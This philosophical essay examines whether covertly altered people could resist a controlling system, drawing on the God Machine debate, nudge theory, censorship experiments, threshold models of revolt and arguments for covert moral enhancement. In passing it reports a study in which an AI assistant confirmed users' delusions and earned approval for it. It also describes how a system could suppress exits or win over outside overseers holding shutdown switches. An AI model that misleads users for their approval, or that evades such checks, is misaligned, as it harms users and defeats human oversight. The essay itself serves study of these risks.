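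Most people would hate to have a drink spiked, even if they don't suspect the barman. A person can have a similar standing aversion to others secretly changing her mind, without suspecting any particular change. She then already regards such a change as a loss before she has any reason to think it more likely. If a credible suspicion arises, she already has the objection that step 4 requires.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use "meta-preference" for a preference about one's own preferences and "preference-change preference" for a preference about how those preferences form. Marta wants to stay, and she may be glad that she does, which is a meta-preference. She may also be appalled at the idea that someone secretly made her want to stay, which is a preference-change preference and an example of standing aversion.

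A system could give her the first two attitudes and leave the third unchanged. She would then wholeheartedly approve of her wish, which satisfies endorsement-based theories of autonomy, but she would still have a strong motive to complain if she learned where the wish came from. Franklin and colleagues hold that how a preference forms matters even if the person is happy with the result. They cite the view that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves someone with preferences she can't correctly explain, since she never knew about the process that caused them.

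This argument concerns what people have reason to want, and it doesn't establish how many people want it or how strongly. Some may not care how they came to be kinder or more content. Others may care but think the benefits are worth it. A citizen who puts the loss from secret interference at 100 might value a world without murder at 500. If switching off the God Machine would bring murder back, she would lose that 500 by resisting. So she could know everything about the machine, dislike it intensely, and still leave it running for a reason she would be happy to give.

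### Leaving the aversion alone or removing it

The table shows how the rule applies to three women. Each faces a burden of 5 if she resists, and they differ only in how much they mind covert alteration.

| Loss she feels | Thinks alteration is a one-in-a-million chance | Thinks it is a one-in-ten chance | Is certain of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Keeps quiet | Resists | Resists |
| 40 | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Resists |
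| 4 | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |

A system that alters a person but leaves her aversion to alteration at 100 depends on secrecy. She does nothing while she thinks the chance of alteration is one in a million, but she will resist once she learns of it.

A system that cuts her aversion to 4 doesn't need secrecy. It could tell her what it did, show her the records, and let her complain, and she would still have no motive to resist. The strong conclusion, that altered people have no motive to resist no matter what they learn, is true of her but not of the woman whose aversion is intact, who lacks a motive only because she doesn't know what was done. The God Machine leaves people able to resent it, so it supports only the weaker conclusion, that altered people have no motive to resist while they don't know about the alteration.

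*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) considers a milder problem related to removing a standing aversion. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on online platforms, can change people's tastes while learning about them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how a film or an article would change someone's preferences and ask her permission before showing it. But they admit that the recommender might first change her meta-preferences (her preferences about her own preferences), and she would then give permission sincerely. They don't know how easy it would be to change her meta-preferences in this way.

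They also say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. The sight of a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. If standing aversion is equally stable, it would be harder for a system to remove than a wish to emigrate.

Another obstacle is that Marta's aversion to secret mind-changing is connected to other attitudes, such as her dislike of being lied to and her anger at people who read her letters. If the system removes all of these, her friends may wonder why she no longer minds when her husband goes through her phone. If it removes only her aversion to secret mind-changing, she will object to her husband reading her diary but not to a machine rewriting her memory of it, and someone may eventually ask her to explain the difference. She could probably think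 of an explanation, but each change the system makes has to fit the rest of her mind, as with her memories of the Norway plan.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems could reshape people's intentions while leaving them with a false sense of control, and that no evolved mechanism protects people against this. If they are right, an AI system could keep suspicion so low that the aversion, however strong, never came into play. But that system would then belong in the top row of the table, where subjects stay quiet only until someone convinces them.

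### Students who didn't want the news

Chen and Yang's list experiment was part of a field experiment on what people do when they can get information their government has kept from them. In 2015, they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already used tools to get around China's internet censorship and divided the rest at random. About two-thirds of the rest received such a tool free for 18 months, and about two-thirds of those recipients also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news.

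Only 55 per cent of the students activated the tool without encouragement. Of those who won a free video-streaming account at the same time, 86 per cent activated it within a week. Among the unencouraged students who actively used the tool, fewer than 5 per cent regularly visited foreign news sites. Ignorance of the censorship can't explain this, since fewer than 1 per cent of students said they were unaware of it.

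The researchers first encouraged students with two months of newsletters that described blocked news sites and explained how their coverage differed from what students could read at home. The newsletters had little effect. For the next two months, the researchers set quizzes and paid $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Among the encouraged students who had activated the tool, time spent reading that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week.

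When the payments stopped, students kept reading. Counting everyone who had been offered the tool, the encouraged students spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the site than the others. After 18 months, about 23 per cent of them paid to renew the tool. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and they were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad. They were no more likely to say they had joined a protest.

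In terms of the rule, these students were almost certain that the state was withholding news, and reading it would have taken almost no effort, but they didn't think they were missing much. Chen and Yang favour this explanation because students valued foreign news more highly once they had read some, although habit or procrastination could also explain part of the pattern. Fear seems less likely, as $2.50 wouldn't reassure a frightened person. Most students also used the tool at least once to look at pornography, which suggests that they weren't very worried about being watched.

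Yang later told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look." He had done that in his own newsletters, but the students ignored them until he paid them to look. A report that a system exists and has altered people may likewise fail to move someone like Marta if she places little value on what it took from her. She may have to try living without its influence before she can tell what that was worth.

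The experiment also gives some hope, because a few months of small payments partly reversed the students' indifference. In that respect, they are more like the woman whose aversion is intact than the woman whose aversion the system has removed. But nobody had secretly altered the students' minds. Censorship restricts what information reaches people but leaves them able to respond to it, and the experiment worked because the students still could. It can't show how people would behave if a system had removed that ability. Reading blocked news is also very different from resisting the government that blocks it.

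### Conversations that users liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were losing touch with reality or their own values while using Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. The researchers could seldom tell from a chat log what someone's values were, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation had severe potential if the assistant confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against her.

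AI classifiers rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent, making it the most common severe kind. The researchers also found evidence that harm had actually happened, involving beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted sending romantic messages that the assistant had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs continued to hold them.

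Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate collection of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than conversations in general, as did those in which the user had actually adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really theirs.

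The rule would predict this pattern. A man who now believes his colleagues are spying on him doesn't think the assistant has misled him, so he sees nothing to complain about and may be grateful. By contrast, a woman who is ashamed of a message she sent knows what she has lost. However, the method partly produces this contrast, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by the regret users expressed, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

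The ratings have other weaknesses. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Most users never rate anything, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The classifiers also made mistakes, although more than 95 per cent of their judgements came within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

Approval matters more if developers use it to train the next model. Training a system only on thumbs up would to some extent reward it for misleading people in ways they enjoyed, even if nobody planned it. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how often the replies were disempowering.

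Few of these users resemble Marta. They typed their questions themselves, often asking whether they were in the wrong or what they should do, and many clearly wanted someone else to decide. Deferring to advice isn't the same as being secretly changed, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't necessarily disempowering. Each transcript also covers only one conversation, so it can't show whether a contented user changed her mind a month later, or whether she ever had a standing aversion that the assistant could have weakened.

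Neither study measured whether the Beijing students or the Claude users still objected to secret interference, so there is no evidence that either group had lost that objection. To find out whether removing it would stop people from complaining, researchers would have to measure how much a group minded covert alteration, secretly make them mind it less, tell them what had happened, and see who complained, which no ethics committee would allow.

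## What it takes to resist or withdraw

Suppose Marta suspects that the system altered her and minds enough to do something about it. She now has the motive that step 4 requires. According to step 5, she also needs the means, which is at least one option that the system leaves open. Leaving is probably the easiest option, because she doesn't have to persuade anyone else, but it still depends on four conditions:

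1. She can still think of leaving.
2. She knows a way out that works.
3. Her decision lasts until she has acted on it.
4. Leaving restores her old attitudes, or at least stops the system from changing them again.

Her chance of getting away is the product of her chances of meeting each condition, given that she has met the earlier ones. If each of the four chances is 0.9, her overall chance is 0.66. If the system lowers one of them to 0.01, her overall chance falls to about 0.007. The system can therefore almost always keep her in by making one condition very hard to meet, even if she is likely to meet each of the others.

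### How a system can keep her in

A system could make anyone who thinks about leaving it forget the idea, much as the God Machine of 2016 can make a would-be murderer forget the plan to kill. Marta might then dislike the system intensely and decide every Monday to leave, but remember nothing of it on Tuesday. A colleague might notice, though, if she announced the same decision every week as if it were new.

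It could also hide a real exit, like an unlocked door that everyone believes is locked, or provide one that doesn't work. In Harris's example of the swapped painkillers, the patient wrongly thinks she has a way out of her illness. Harris quotes Cassius in *Julius Caesar*, who says he can shake off tyranny whenever he likes by killing himself. A false exit offers the same comfort. It may even make people less likely to escape than if they had no exit, because those who think they can already leave have little reason to look for another way out.

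To use a real exit, Marta must know that the system exists and can reach her, but she doesn't have to know when it acts. Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, draw this distinction for brain implants. Under "type transparency" a patient knows that she has the device and what it generally does, and under "token transparency" she also finds out each time it acts. Their imaginary patient Maya has an implant that predicts and prevents epileptic seizures, and its warnings make her so anxious that she chooses a mode without them. She no longer knows when the implant acts, but she still knows that it is there, and Kiener and Douglas think this general knowledge is important for keeping the option to end a treatment.

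Marta's decision must then last long enough for her to act on it. If the system has a 5 per cent chance each day of finding and reversing her intention to leave, there is a 95 per cent chance that she will still want to leave tomorrow, about a 21 per cent chance after a month, and about a 1 per cent chance after three months. Waiting periods usually protect people from rash decisions, but here a waiting period would mostly give the system more chances to change her mind.

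Disconnecting prevents further changes to her mind, but it won't undo the earlier ones or bring back her wish to emigrate. She might reconnect within a week because she likes the life the system gave her. Whether an old attitude returns depends on whether the system has to keep intervening to suppress it. A calm mood that an implant maintains with repeated pulses may lift when the pulses stop, but a memory that the system rewrote once will remain altered after she disconnects.

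Savulescu and Persson's God Machine, a 2012 thought experiment set in 2050, leaves every part of this route open to most people. Children can disconnect when they grow up, and wanting to disconnect isn't a grave wrong, so the machine has no reason to interfere. But if a man wanted to disconnect so that he could murder his neighbour, the machine would presumably remove his plan to kill and with it his reason for leaving. Armed rebels would fail too if their plans involved murder.

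### Who could review the God Machine

People who stay connected might still want to change how the machine works. Harris asks how anyone would have its operations "regulated, challenged, or even reviewed", as governments can be in liberal democracies. Persson and Savulescu, who hadn't dealt with this in their original paper, reply that we can imagine a democratically elected assembly reviewing the machine regularly. Some kinds of act that the machine permits will be borderline, and the case for preventing one of them grows stronger if people start to commit it often.

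Other acts are permanently on one of two lists. Killing and torturing innocent people who don't consent are on the black list, and some acts that the machine must permit are on the white list. The machine interferes if members of the assembly are deciding to change either list. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy, and they cite Hitler's rise in 1933 as a reminder that democracies can go badly wrong.

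The assembly has real power over borderline acts, but its evidence about them is one-sided. Members can count how often people commit an act that the machine permits. Once the machine prevents the act, nobody commits it, so members can't easily tell whether the ban is still necessary or whether it stops people it shouldn't. They would need a log of the machine's interventions, which Persson and Savulescu don't mention. Without one, members will keep finding reasons to ban more acts but seldom to lift a ban.

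If the white list covered criticising the machine, campaigning against it and disconnecting from it, no later majority could use the machine to stop people from doing those things. That would partly answer Sparrow's objection that a machine able to remove one intention could remove any other. But Persson and Savulescu don't say what belongs on the list, and someone would have to decide that before the machine was running.

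The assembly has no real power over the permanent lists. Many constitutions also bar the legislature from changing some rules. Germany's, for example, forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity. But a German politician can propose such an amendment, argue for it, vote for it, and then lose in court. She knows she lost and can complain about it. A member of the God Machine's assembly finds that she no longer supports the change. The machine could enforce the same limit by ignoring the vote, without altering anyone's mind.

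Altering the members also makes their votes less informative. If they vote unanimously to keep the black list, we can't tell whether they approve of it or the machine changed their minds. Their votes on borderline acts are informative only if the machine leaves them alone on those questions. They can't check this by introspection, and the machine monitors every human, so there is no unaltered outsider to check it for them.

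If the machine engineered all future children to be blind, as in Harris's example, they wouldn't know what they were missing. An assembly of such people could learn from old books that their ancestors had been able to see, but might still feel no urgency about restoring an ability none of them had ever had.

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, discusses a similar problem with governments that influence people's choices by making small changes to their surroundings. Critics say this lets some people impose their will on others. Schmidt replies that citizens can avoid this if the influence is suitably transparent and democratically controlled. The God Machine's permanent lists meet neither condition, because the assembly can't change them and its members can't tell when the machine has changed their minds.

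### Resisting an influence without noticing it

Schmidt defends the influences that economists and philosophers call nudges. A cafeteria might place salads at eye level so that more people choose them, or a form might register drivers as organ donors unless they tick a box. Nudges are much weaker than a controlling system, but scholars debating them have closely examined whether people can resist what they don't notice.

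Many writers think people can't easily resist an influence they can't notice. The most influential account comes from Yashar Saghai, who holds that someone can easily resist an influence only if she can become aware of the pressure on her and inhibit the urge it produces, and her circumstances don't make either of these much of an effort. If he is right, step 1 of the argument would already do much to show that she lacks the means to resist.

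De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, deny that people must be aware of a nudge to resist it. They imagine Giovanni, the head of a company, who wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks and secretly has them placed at eye level in the cafeteria. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body. He looks for something healthier and buys it, with no idea that the position of the snacks might affect his choice or that anyone arranged them for that purpose. De Marco and Douglas think he has easily resisted the nudge.

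The snacks never tempted Jacob, so he arguably had nothing to resist. De Marco and Douglas therefore add Liliana, who is on a diet and is tempted by the food in front of her. She reminds herself why she is dieting and walks on. In another version, she weakens the temptation by imagining that the chocolate pudding is mud. Like Jacob, she doesn't know about Giovanni's plan.

Neither of them intends to defy the nudge, so a critic could insist that neither resists it. De Marco and Douglas agree that intending to defy a nudge is one way to resist it, but they doubt that it is the kind of resistance that matters morally. Suppose a nudge barely affects a diner, and she can easily choose the pudding she would have chosen without it. If resistance required an intention to defy the nudge, there would be a strong reason against using it on her whenever she couldn't easily discover it, which they find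 hard to believe.

Their examples show that a person may have the means to resist even if step 1 is true. But Jacob and Liliana each enter the cafeteria with a goal that Giovanni hasn't changed. If he had secretly removed Jacob's interest in his physique, Jacob might have bought the snacks without a struggle. A person can therefore resist without noticing the alteration if the system changes one desire and leaves opposing goals in place. Marta might still move to Bergen to care for her sister, acting against her new wish to stay without suspecting where it came from. If the system had also changed her feelings about her sister, she would have no reason to go.

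Noticing an influence often does little to weaken it. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews the experiments and concludes that making a nudge more transparent generally doesn't make it less effective. De Marco and Douglas report similar findings but think these can apply to only some types of nudge, at most. They also describe how openness could strengthen a nudge. If an employer enrols staff in a pension scheme by default and explains why, the staff may take the default as expert advice and be less inclined to opt out.

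These experiments don't show that people tried to resist and failed. Someone who learns about the pension default may keep it because she wants a pension. Alex, another of Kiener and Douglas's imaginary patients, is a clearer example of awareness without resistance. When his implant detects a possible seizure, it gives him a strong urge to rest. He relies on the device and finds the urge hard to resist. Kiener and Douglas think this may increase his autonomy overall, because he wants to avoid seizures. But the same technique could be used for a purpose he rejects, and knowing about it wouldn't give him the strength to resist the urge.

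Control over a device doesn't guarantee resistance either. Daniel can adjust his own implant and discovers a setting that makes him profoundly calm. He keeps increasing the intensity and frequency of the pulses until the pursuit of calm dominates his life. Awareness therefore lets people combat an alteration only if they still have a reason to combat it and enough self-control to act on that reason.

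### When people resist together

People who can't resist alone may be able to resist as a crowd, because joining a protest is safer when many others have joined. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding what you want because you fear the consequences of saying it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) notes that researchers have used this idea to explain why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union took people by surprise. Before such a revolt, many people secretly want change, so a few visible protesters can bring out a large crowd.

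Covert alteration can remove people's wish to resist. A demonstration of fifty people may encourage thousands more if everyone in the city secretly hates the government, but if a system has made them content, they may see no reason to protest. Even if the system has altered only a few of them, the rest may still fail to act.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, shows how this could happen. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will join them, which is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for her. The model works in rounds:

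number acting in the next round = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number acting now

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for the number of others who must riot before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees this and joins in. Two people are now rioting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

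Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person breaks a window as before, but nobody joins, because two people now need to see two rioters first and everyone else needs to see at least three. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker, though only one member is different. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does.

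A controlling system could make the same change by altering one woman's mind very slightly. She could keep her grievance and become only a little more cautious, so that she wants two companions instead of one before she joins in. The average threshold in the square would rise from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference too small for any survey to detect. Nobody has altered the other 99 people, yet 98 of them do nothing, and their failure to revolt is no sign that they consent.

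The effect depends on whose threshold the system raises. If it raises one person's threshold from 50 to 51, fifty people still riot. If it raises the instigator's threshold from 0 to 1, nobody riots. To prevent a revolt with so little interference, the system needs to know everyone's threshold fairly exactly. A machine that reads minds could learn this, but ordinary governments can't.

Real people are less predictable than the people in Granovetter's model, and this can help them. Macy and Evtushenko changed the model so that people sometimes act before they reach their threshold or hold back after they reach it. In one version, a person who wants two companions has about a 45 per cent chance of joining a lone rioter in each round, which makes the gap that stopped the second crowd much easier to cross.

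In simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds clustered around 25, only a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly, and the rest failed. With a small amount of randomness, participation reached 100 per cent within about 25 rounds. Randomness had a larger effect in groups of 1,000, because a large group has more chances for somebody to act early, and a much smaller effect in groups of ten. It didn't raise average participation when thresholds were evenly spread, as in Granovetter's example, except for one randomly placed gap.

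A single covert alteration can stop a revolt, but it is an unreliable way to control a large population. A system that monitors people continuously could alter each new instigator as she appeared, but each additional alteration would be another chance for somebody to notice.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the altered person

All these forms of resistance begin with people the system can alter. Apart from any legal remedies, designers could build in checks that work even if those people never complain.

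One option is a fixed expiry date. The system switches itself off after, say, five years, and no one it controls can postpone this. The difficulty is that a whole population might renew the system because of attitudes it gave them. Kiener and Douglas describe a similar case. Victor, a pianist with bipolar disorder, has an implant that steadies his mood but removes his passion for music and later makes his hands less dexterous. Other treatments could preserve his playing, but he no longer cares about it, so he keeps consenting to the implant. He may be competent and well informed, yet the implant caused the indifference that leads him to keep it. It would be better to hold the renewal vote after the system has expired, although some of the voters' altered attitudes might outlast it.

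Regular disconnection would let people judge the system while it is off. In another version of Victor's story, he wants to stop taking a drug for a hand tremor because playing well no longer matters to him. Kiener and Douglas think his doctors shouldn't simply accept this. They suggest repeated discussions, or weakening or pausing the implant while he decides.

A pause helps only if it lasts long enough for the effect to wear off. If an induced attitude loses half its strength every 30 days, 85 per cent of it remains after a week and about an eighth after three months. A pause may also bring back the illness that the implant was treating, and Victor might not decide any better during a manic episode. Pausing the God Machine would let some murders happen. Disconnecting only a few people at a time would reduce the number, but the experiment might still be hard to justify to the victims.

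A system could also send a record of every alteration to someone beyond its reach. Kiener and Douglas suggest a form of delayed disclosure for implants, in which doctors withhold some details at first but commit to revealing them later. Similarly, a record-keeper could tell each person after a year what the system had changed, whether or not she had asked. But the system might leave out the alterations that its controllers most want to hide, and a person who has lost her aversion to covert alteration might read an accurate record and not object. The record would also contain her most private thoughts, including any crimes she had once intended to commit, so whoever kept it could blackmail her.

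Finally, unaltered outsiders could hold the power to stop the system. Suppose ten of them each have a switch, and the system has a 90 per cent chance of winning over each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains able to use their switch is still about 65 per cent. But if each also has a 2 per cent chance per year of stopping the system by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown in a given year is about 18 per cent. Requiring several outsiders to agree would prevent most of these mistakes, but the system could then keep running by winning over fewer of them.

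The God Machine has no such outsiders because it monitors everyone. Its designers could exempt a small group, but those people could then commit murder, which the machine prevents everyone else from doing, and could threaten to switch it off to get their way. Somebody would have to keep them in check, and everyone else would be subject to the machine.

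## Secrecy, autonomy and consent

Under most of the safeguards described so far, people would learn what a system had done to them, or at least someone else would. The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues instead that if a society must make its members morally better by biological means, it should do so without their knowledge. He agrees that people who don't know about a change won't resist it, and he counts this as an advantage.

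### Why awareness might spoil the effect

In *The Epistemology of Moral Bioenhancement* (2016), Crutchfield first asked whether such a programme would work. He considers adding a chemical to the public water supply to change people's moral beliefs, so that enough of them act differently to deal with problems such as climate change and terrorism. He assumes too few people would volunteer, so the programme must be compulsory. The authorities can either announce it, as they do with fluoride, or keep it secret.

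Suppose the chemical makes a woman believe it is wrong to eat beef. She remembers thinking last month that it was fine, and she knows she has learned nothing about beef since. The reasonable response is to reject the new belief or suspend judgement, and Crutchfield assumes that people rarely act on moral beliefs they have no justification for. He calls this the reflection problem. It can arise even if she has never heard of the programme, so secrecy alone doesn't solve it. The chemical must also give her some support for the belief, such as a moral intuition that fits it. The system that changed Marta's wish to emigrate had a similar problem until it also changed her reasons.

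If the programme is public, supplying the intuition creates two new problems. Crutchfield calls the first the moral hallucination problem. If someone knows that she is hallucinating a red square, the hallucination gives her no reason to believe that a red square is there, though one may be. Likewise, if she knows that a chemical caused her moral intuition, the intuition gives her no reason to believe that it is true. The second, which he calls the trustworthiness problem, is that she will also doubt whoever chose the intuition. People let dentists and scientists decide about fluoride because they trust them to know about teeth, but few people in a democracy accept anyone as an expert on morality. The chemical changes the beliefs only of those who disagree with the administrators, and they have the least reason to trust the administrators' judgement.

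Crutchfield doesn't think it would help to change people's motives instead of their beliefs. He describes a smoker who wakes up wanting a cigarette but distrusts the feeling because she knows it comes from her addiction. Someone who knew a programme had put her off meat would distrust her distaste for it too.

The smoker is a poor example for Crutchfield's purpose, because many smokers know where the craving comes from and light up anyway. The choice-blindness experiments also suggest that people who wrongly think they hold an opinion will often invent reasons for it. A public programme might therefore change behaviour quite well. Even if Crutchfield is right, he has shown only that an effective programme would have to be secret, and he says he has left open whether it would be ethical.

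### The moral case for a covert programme

In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert. He assumes that the enhancement is safe and effective, and that humanity needs it to prevent "ultimate harm", a catastrophe that kills everyone or leaves the survivors with lives not worth living. Doctors could give it to children along with their vaccinations. They would enter it in the children's medical records if the program were open, but in a covert program only a few people would know, and neither the children nor their parents would ever hear of it.

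Crutchfield judges the programme by the values that govern public health measures such as quarantine, because it protects the whole population. He argues that fewer people would avoid a secret treatment, so the catastrophe would be less likely. Nobody would suffer from knowing that others had changed them against their wishes. The state wouldn't have to fine or imprison people for refusing, and the rich couldn't escape by paying the fines. He concludes that secrecy does better on utility, liberty, equality and fairness, while openness does better on transparency, solidarity and perhaps trust. He has no method for ranking these values, but he thinks the first four have been more central to moral and political philosophy, so anyone who prefers openness must show that the others matter more.

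The point about liberty is the weakest. A covert programme punishes nobody for refusing, but only because nobody gets the chance to refuse. If that counted as respecting liberty, a government that secretly destroyed its critics' letters would respect liberty more than one that fined people for writing them. Secrecy also creates inequality between the few who know what is in the vaccine and everyone else. Crutchfield says compulsion creates this kind of inequality whether or not the programme is covert, but people in an open programme would at least know what the administrators were doing to them.

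Someone who can't accept secretly altering every child can use Crutchfield's conditional to conclude that moral enhancement shouldn't be compulsory. Crutchfield recognises this, and says that the remaining choices would be a voluntary programme or none. But in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he argues that the enhancement should be both compulsory and covert.

### Whether knowing helps people to resist

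Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, makes two objections to the argument. He questions whether moral enhancement is a public health measure at all. He also argues, according to Crutchfield, that the state may restrict liberty to protect public health only if it can identify a specific harm and how it will occur, and has direct evidence that the threat is imminent or would be without the restriction. Quarantine passes this test, but a plan to prevent unspecified catastrophes does not. Crutchfield, in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, replies that tobacco taxes would also fail, as would isolating people with a newly discovered disease. Crutchfield is probably right that the test is too strict, but that doesn't show that a vague threat justifies altering everybody.

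Zambrano's other objection concerns autonomy. Crutchfield divides autonomy into independence from outside influence and authenticity, meaning that a person's attitudes are their own. He thinks that open and covert programmes reduce independence equally, because the drug is the same. Zambrano answers that people who know about the drug are "in an epistemic position to combat the effects of the manipulation". They can then embrace or reject their new desires, which people who don't know about the drug can't do.

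Crutchfield replies that a fair comparison must assume that both programmes work. An open programme works only if most people can't overcome its effects, so Zambrano can't assume that they can. Crutchfield adds that knowing about an influence often doesn't remove it. Two identical grey squares look different when one has a darker frame than the other, even to someone who knows that the squares are the same. Moral enhancement might similarly make some features of a situation more noticeable, and knowing about it might not remove that effect either.

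This reply is hard to reconcile with the 2016 argument, in which awareness made a programme fail. If awareness makes little difference, as it does in this reply, the authorities could announce the programme and lose hardly anything. Crutchfield partly accepts this. He concludes that an open programme may be preferable if people are helpless against the enhancement, though he thinks knowing about it might be too great a burden for them. He regards how well people could resist as partly a question for research.

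The grey squares also support Zambrano's argument more than Crutchfield allows. A decorator who knows about the illusion still sees two shades, but she can stop it from affecting what she believes and does, so she won't repaint one square to match the other. Similarly, someone might feel a surge of chemically induced sympathy and decide not to act on it. The experiments with warnings suggest that whether such resistance works depends on the influence, since people who knew about the bias resisted some chatbots but not the writing assistant.

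A later critic of Crutchfield gives a reason for openness that holds even if people can't overcome the drug. The critic doubts that anyone can simply reject a deeply held desire. If you learned that somebody had given you your wish to help the people you love, you would probably still want to help them. But people who know about the programme in advance can refuse the drug and accept the penalty, whereas under a covert programme somebody else makes that choice for them. This argument is stronger than Zambrano's because it applies however the drug works. Still, openness doesn't make a compulsory programme voluntary, because a choice between a drug and prison leaves people little freedom, and young children couldn't make even that choice.

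### Attitudes that feel like one's own

Crutchfield thinks secrecy is better for authenticity, because people who don't know about the programme will find it easier to accept their new attitudes as their own. Zambrano objects with the case of an evil genius who secretly makes people morally worse. The victims also accept their new desires as their own, so on Crutchfield's view those desires are authentic, which Zambrano finds implausible.

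Crutchfield accepts that the desires covert enhancement produces are authentic. He argues that if authentic attitudes had to originate in the person herself, nobody would have any, because evolution and experience together cause everything we think. For example, a display of watermelons at the front of a grocery store makes a customer want one. If her desire is authentic, so are the desires that covert enhancement produces. If it isn't, we are all less autonomous than we think, and covert enhancement is no different from other influences on us.

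A third possibility is a historical account of autonomy, such as Mele's, on which autonomy depends on how the outside cause worked. The customer can see the watermelons and remember that her fridge is full, but the genius's victim can't see what is influencing him, and the genius may have changed the beliefs and values that would have held him back.

Authenticity in Crutchfield's sense is also so easy to produce that it doesn't count in favour of secrecy. Any secret manipulation produces it if the victim suspects nothing, whatever the manipulator's motives. If she would disown the attitude as soon as she learned where it came from, she accepts it only because she doesn't know its source.

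### What the secret costs

The benefit of secrecy is also in dispute. The later critic argues that the British government would not have been justified in disguising its Covid-19 vaccine as a flu vaccine to reach the 3 per cent or so of people who were refusing it in the summer of 2021, because the reduction in risk would have been too small. Nobody has estimated how many people would avoid an open enhancement programme or how much more likely a catastrophe would then be, so we can't tell whether secrecy would achieve much. Crutchfield also counts the distress of people who learn that others are changing them, but leaves out the people who might be pleased that they and their neighbours were becoming kinder.

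The secret might not last. If each person who knows it has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it, five people have about a 40 per cent chance of revealing it within ten years, and a hundred people are almost certain to. In the 2019 paper, Crutchfield suggests that the administrators could take the enhancement too, which might strengthen their moral motivation to stay silent. But it might also make them more motivated to confess. He concedes that discovery could destabilise society, but points out that the catastrophe would too.

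Crutchfield has a reasonable case that awareness would weaken some interventions, but he hasn't shown that secrecy respects people's autonomy better than openness does. The remaining argument is that a covert programme might be justified, despite its wrongs, if nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who claims that the recipients consent to such a programme has to show where that consent comes from.

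### Agreeing beforehand

Savulescu and Persson suggest that people could connect themselves to the God Machine as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Doctors and ethicists use the term "Ulysses contract" for a similar arrangement in psychiatry. A woman with bipolar disorder, for example, might ask her doctors while she is well to treat her during a manic episode even if she then refuses. If she does refuse, everyone can see that her two instructions conflict, and somebody has to decide which to follow.

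Covert alteration removes the conflict. Suppose Marta had asked a system to take away her wish to emigrate, because her mother was ill and she couldn't bear wanting to leave. Afterwards she wouldn't object to the change, which would make the arrangement comfortable. But she also wouldn't object if the system went much further than she had asked, so a breach would be hard to notice.

Ulysses knew what he was agreeing to, but it is less clear whether people can consent to changes whose content and timing stay hidden. Hidden timing is the easier problem, since patients consent to operations under general anaesthetic without knowing when the surgeon will make each cut. Hidden content is harder, because consent covers only what the person could reasonably have expected. A man who asks a system to make him less angry has agreed to shout less at his children. He may not have agreed to forgive the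 partner who defrauded him, and he certainly hasn't agreed to vote for another party, even if anger explains how he votes now.

The nearest established practice is probably authorised deception in research. Some placebo experiments would fail if participants knew exactly what the researchers were testing, which is much the same reason Crutchfield gives for secrecy. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005), Miller, Wendler and Swartzman propose that researchers tell people beforehand that some aspects of the study have been misdescribed, so that participants can agree to be deceived without knowing what the deception is about. An independent panel would check that the consent form is accurate about the major risks and benefits, and the researchers would explain the deception at the end.

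A system could follow this model by telling people what kinds of change it might make, having outsiders check the limits, and disclosing each change later. But someone whose attitudes the system had changed would judge the disclosure by her new attitudes, whereas a participant in an ordinary placebo experiment learns the truth with much the same values she had when she signed. The changed person could withdraw only if she remembered agreeing and still cared about the limits she had set.

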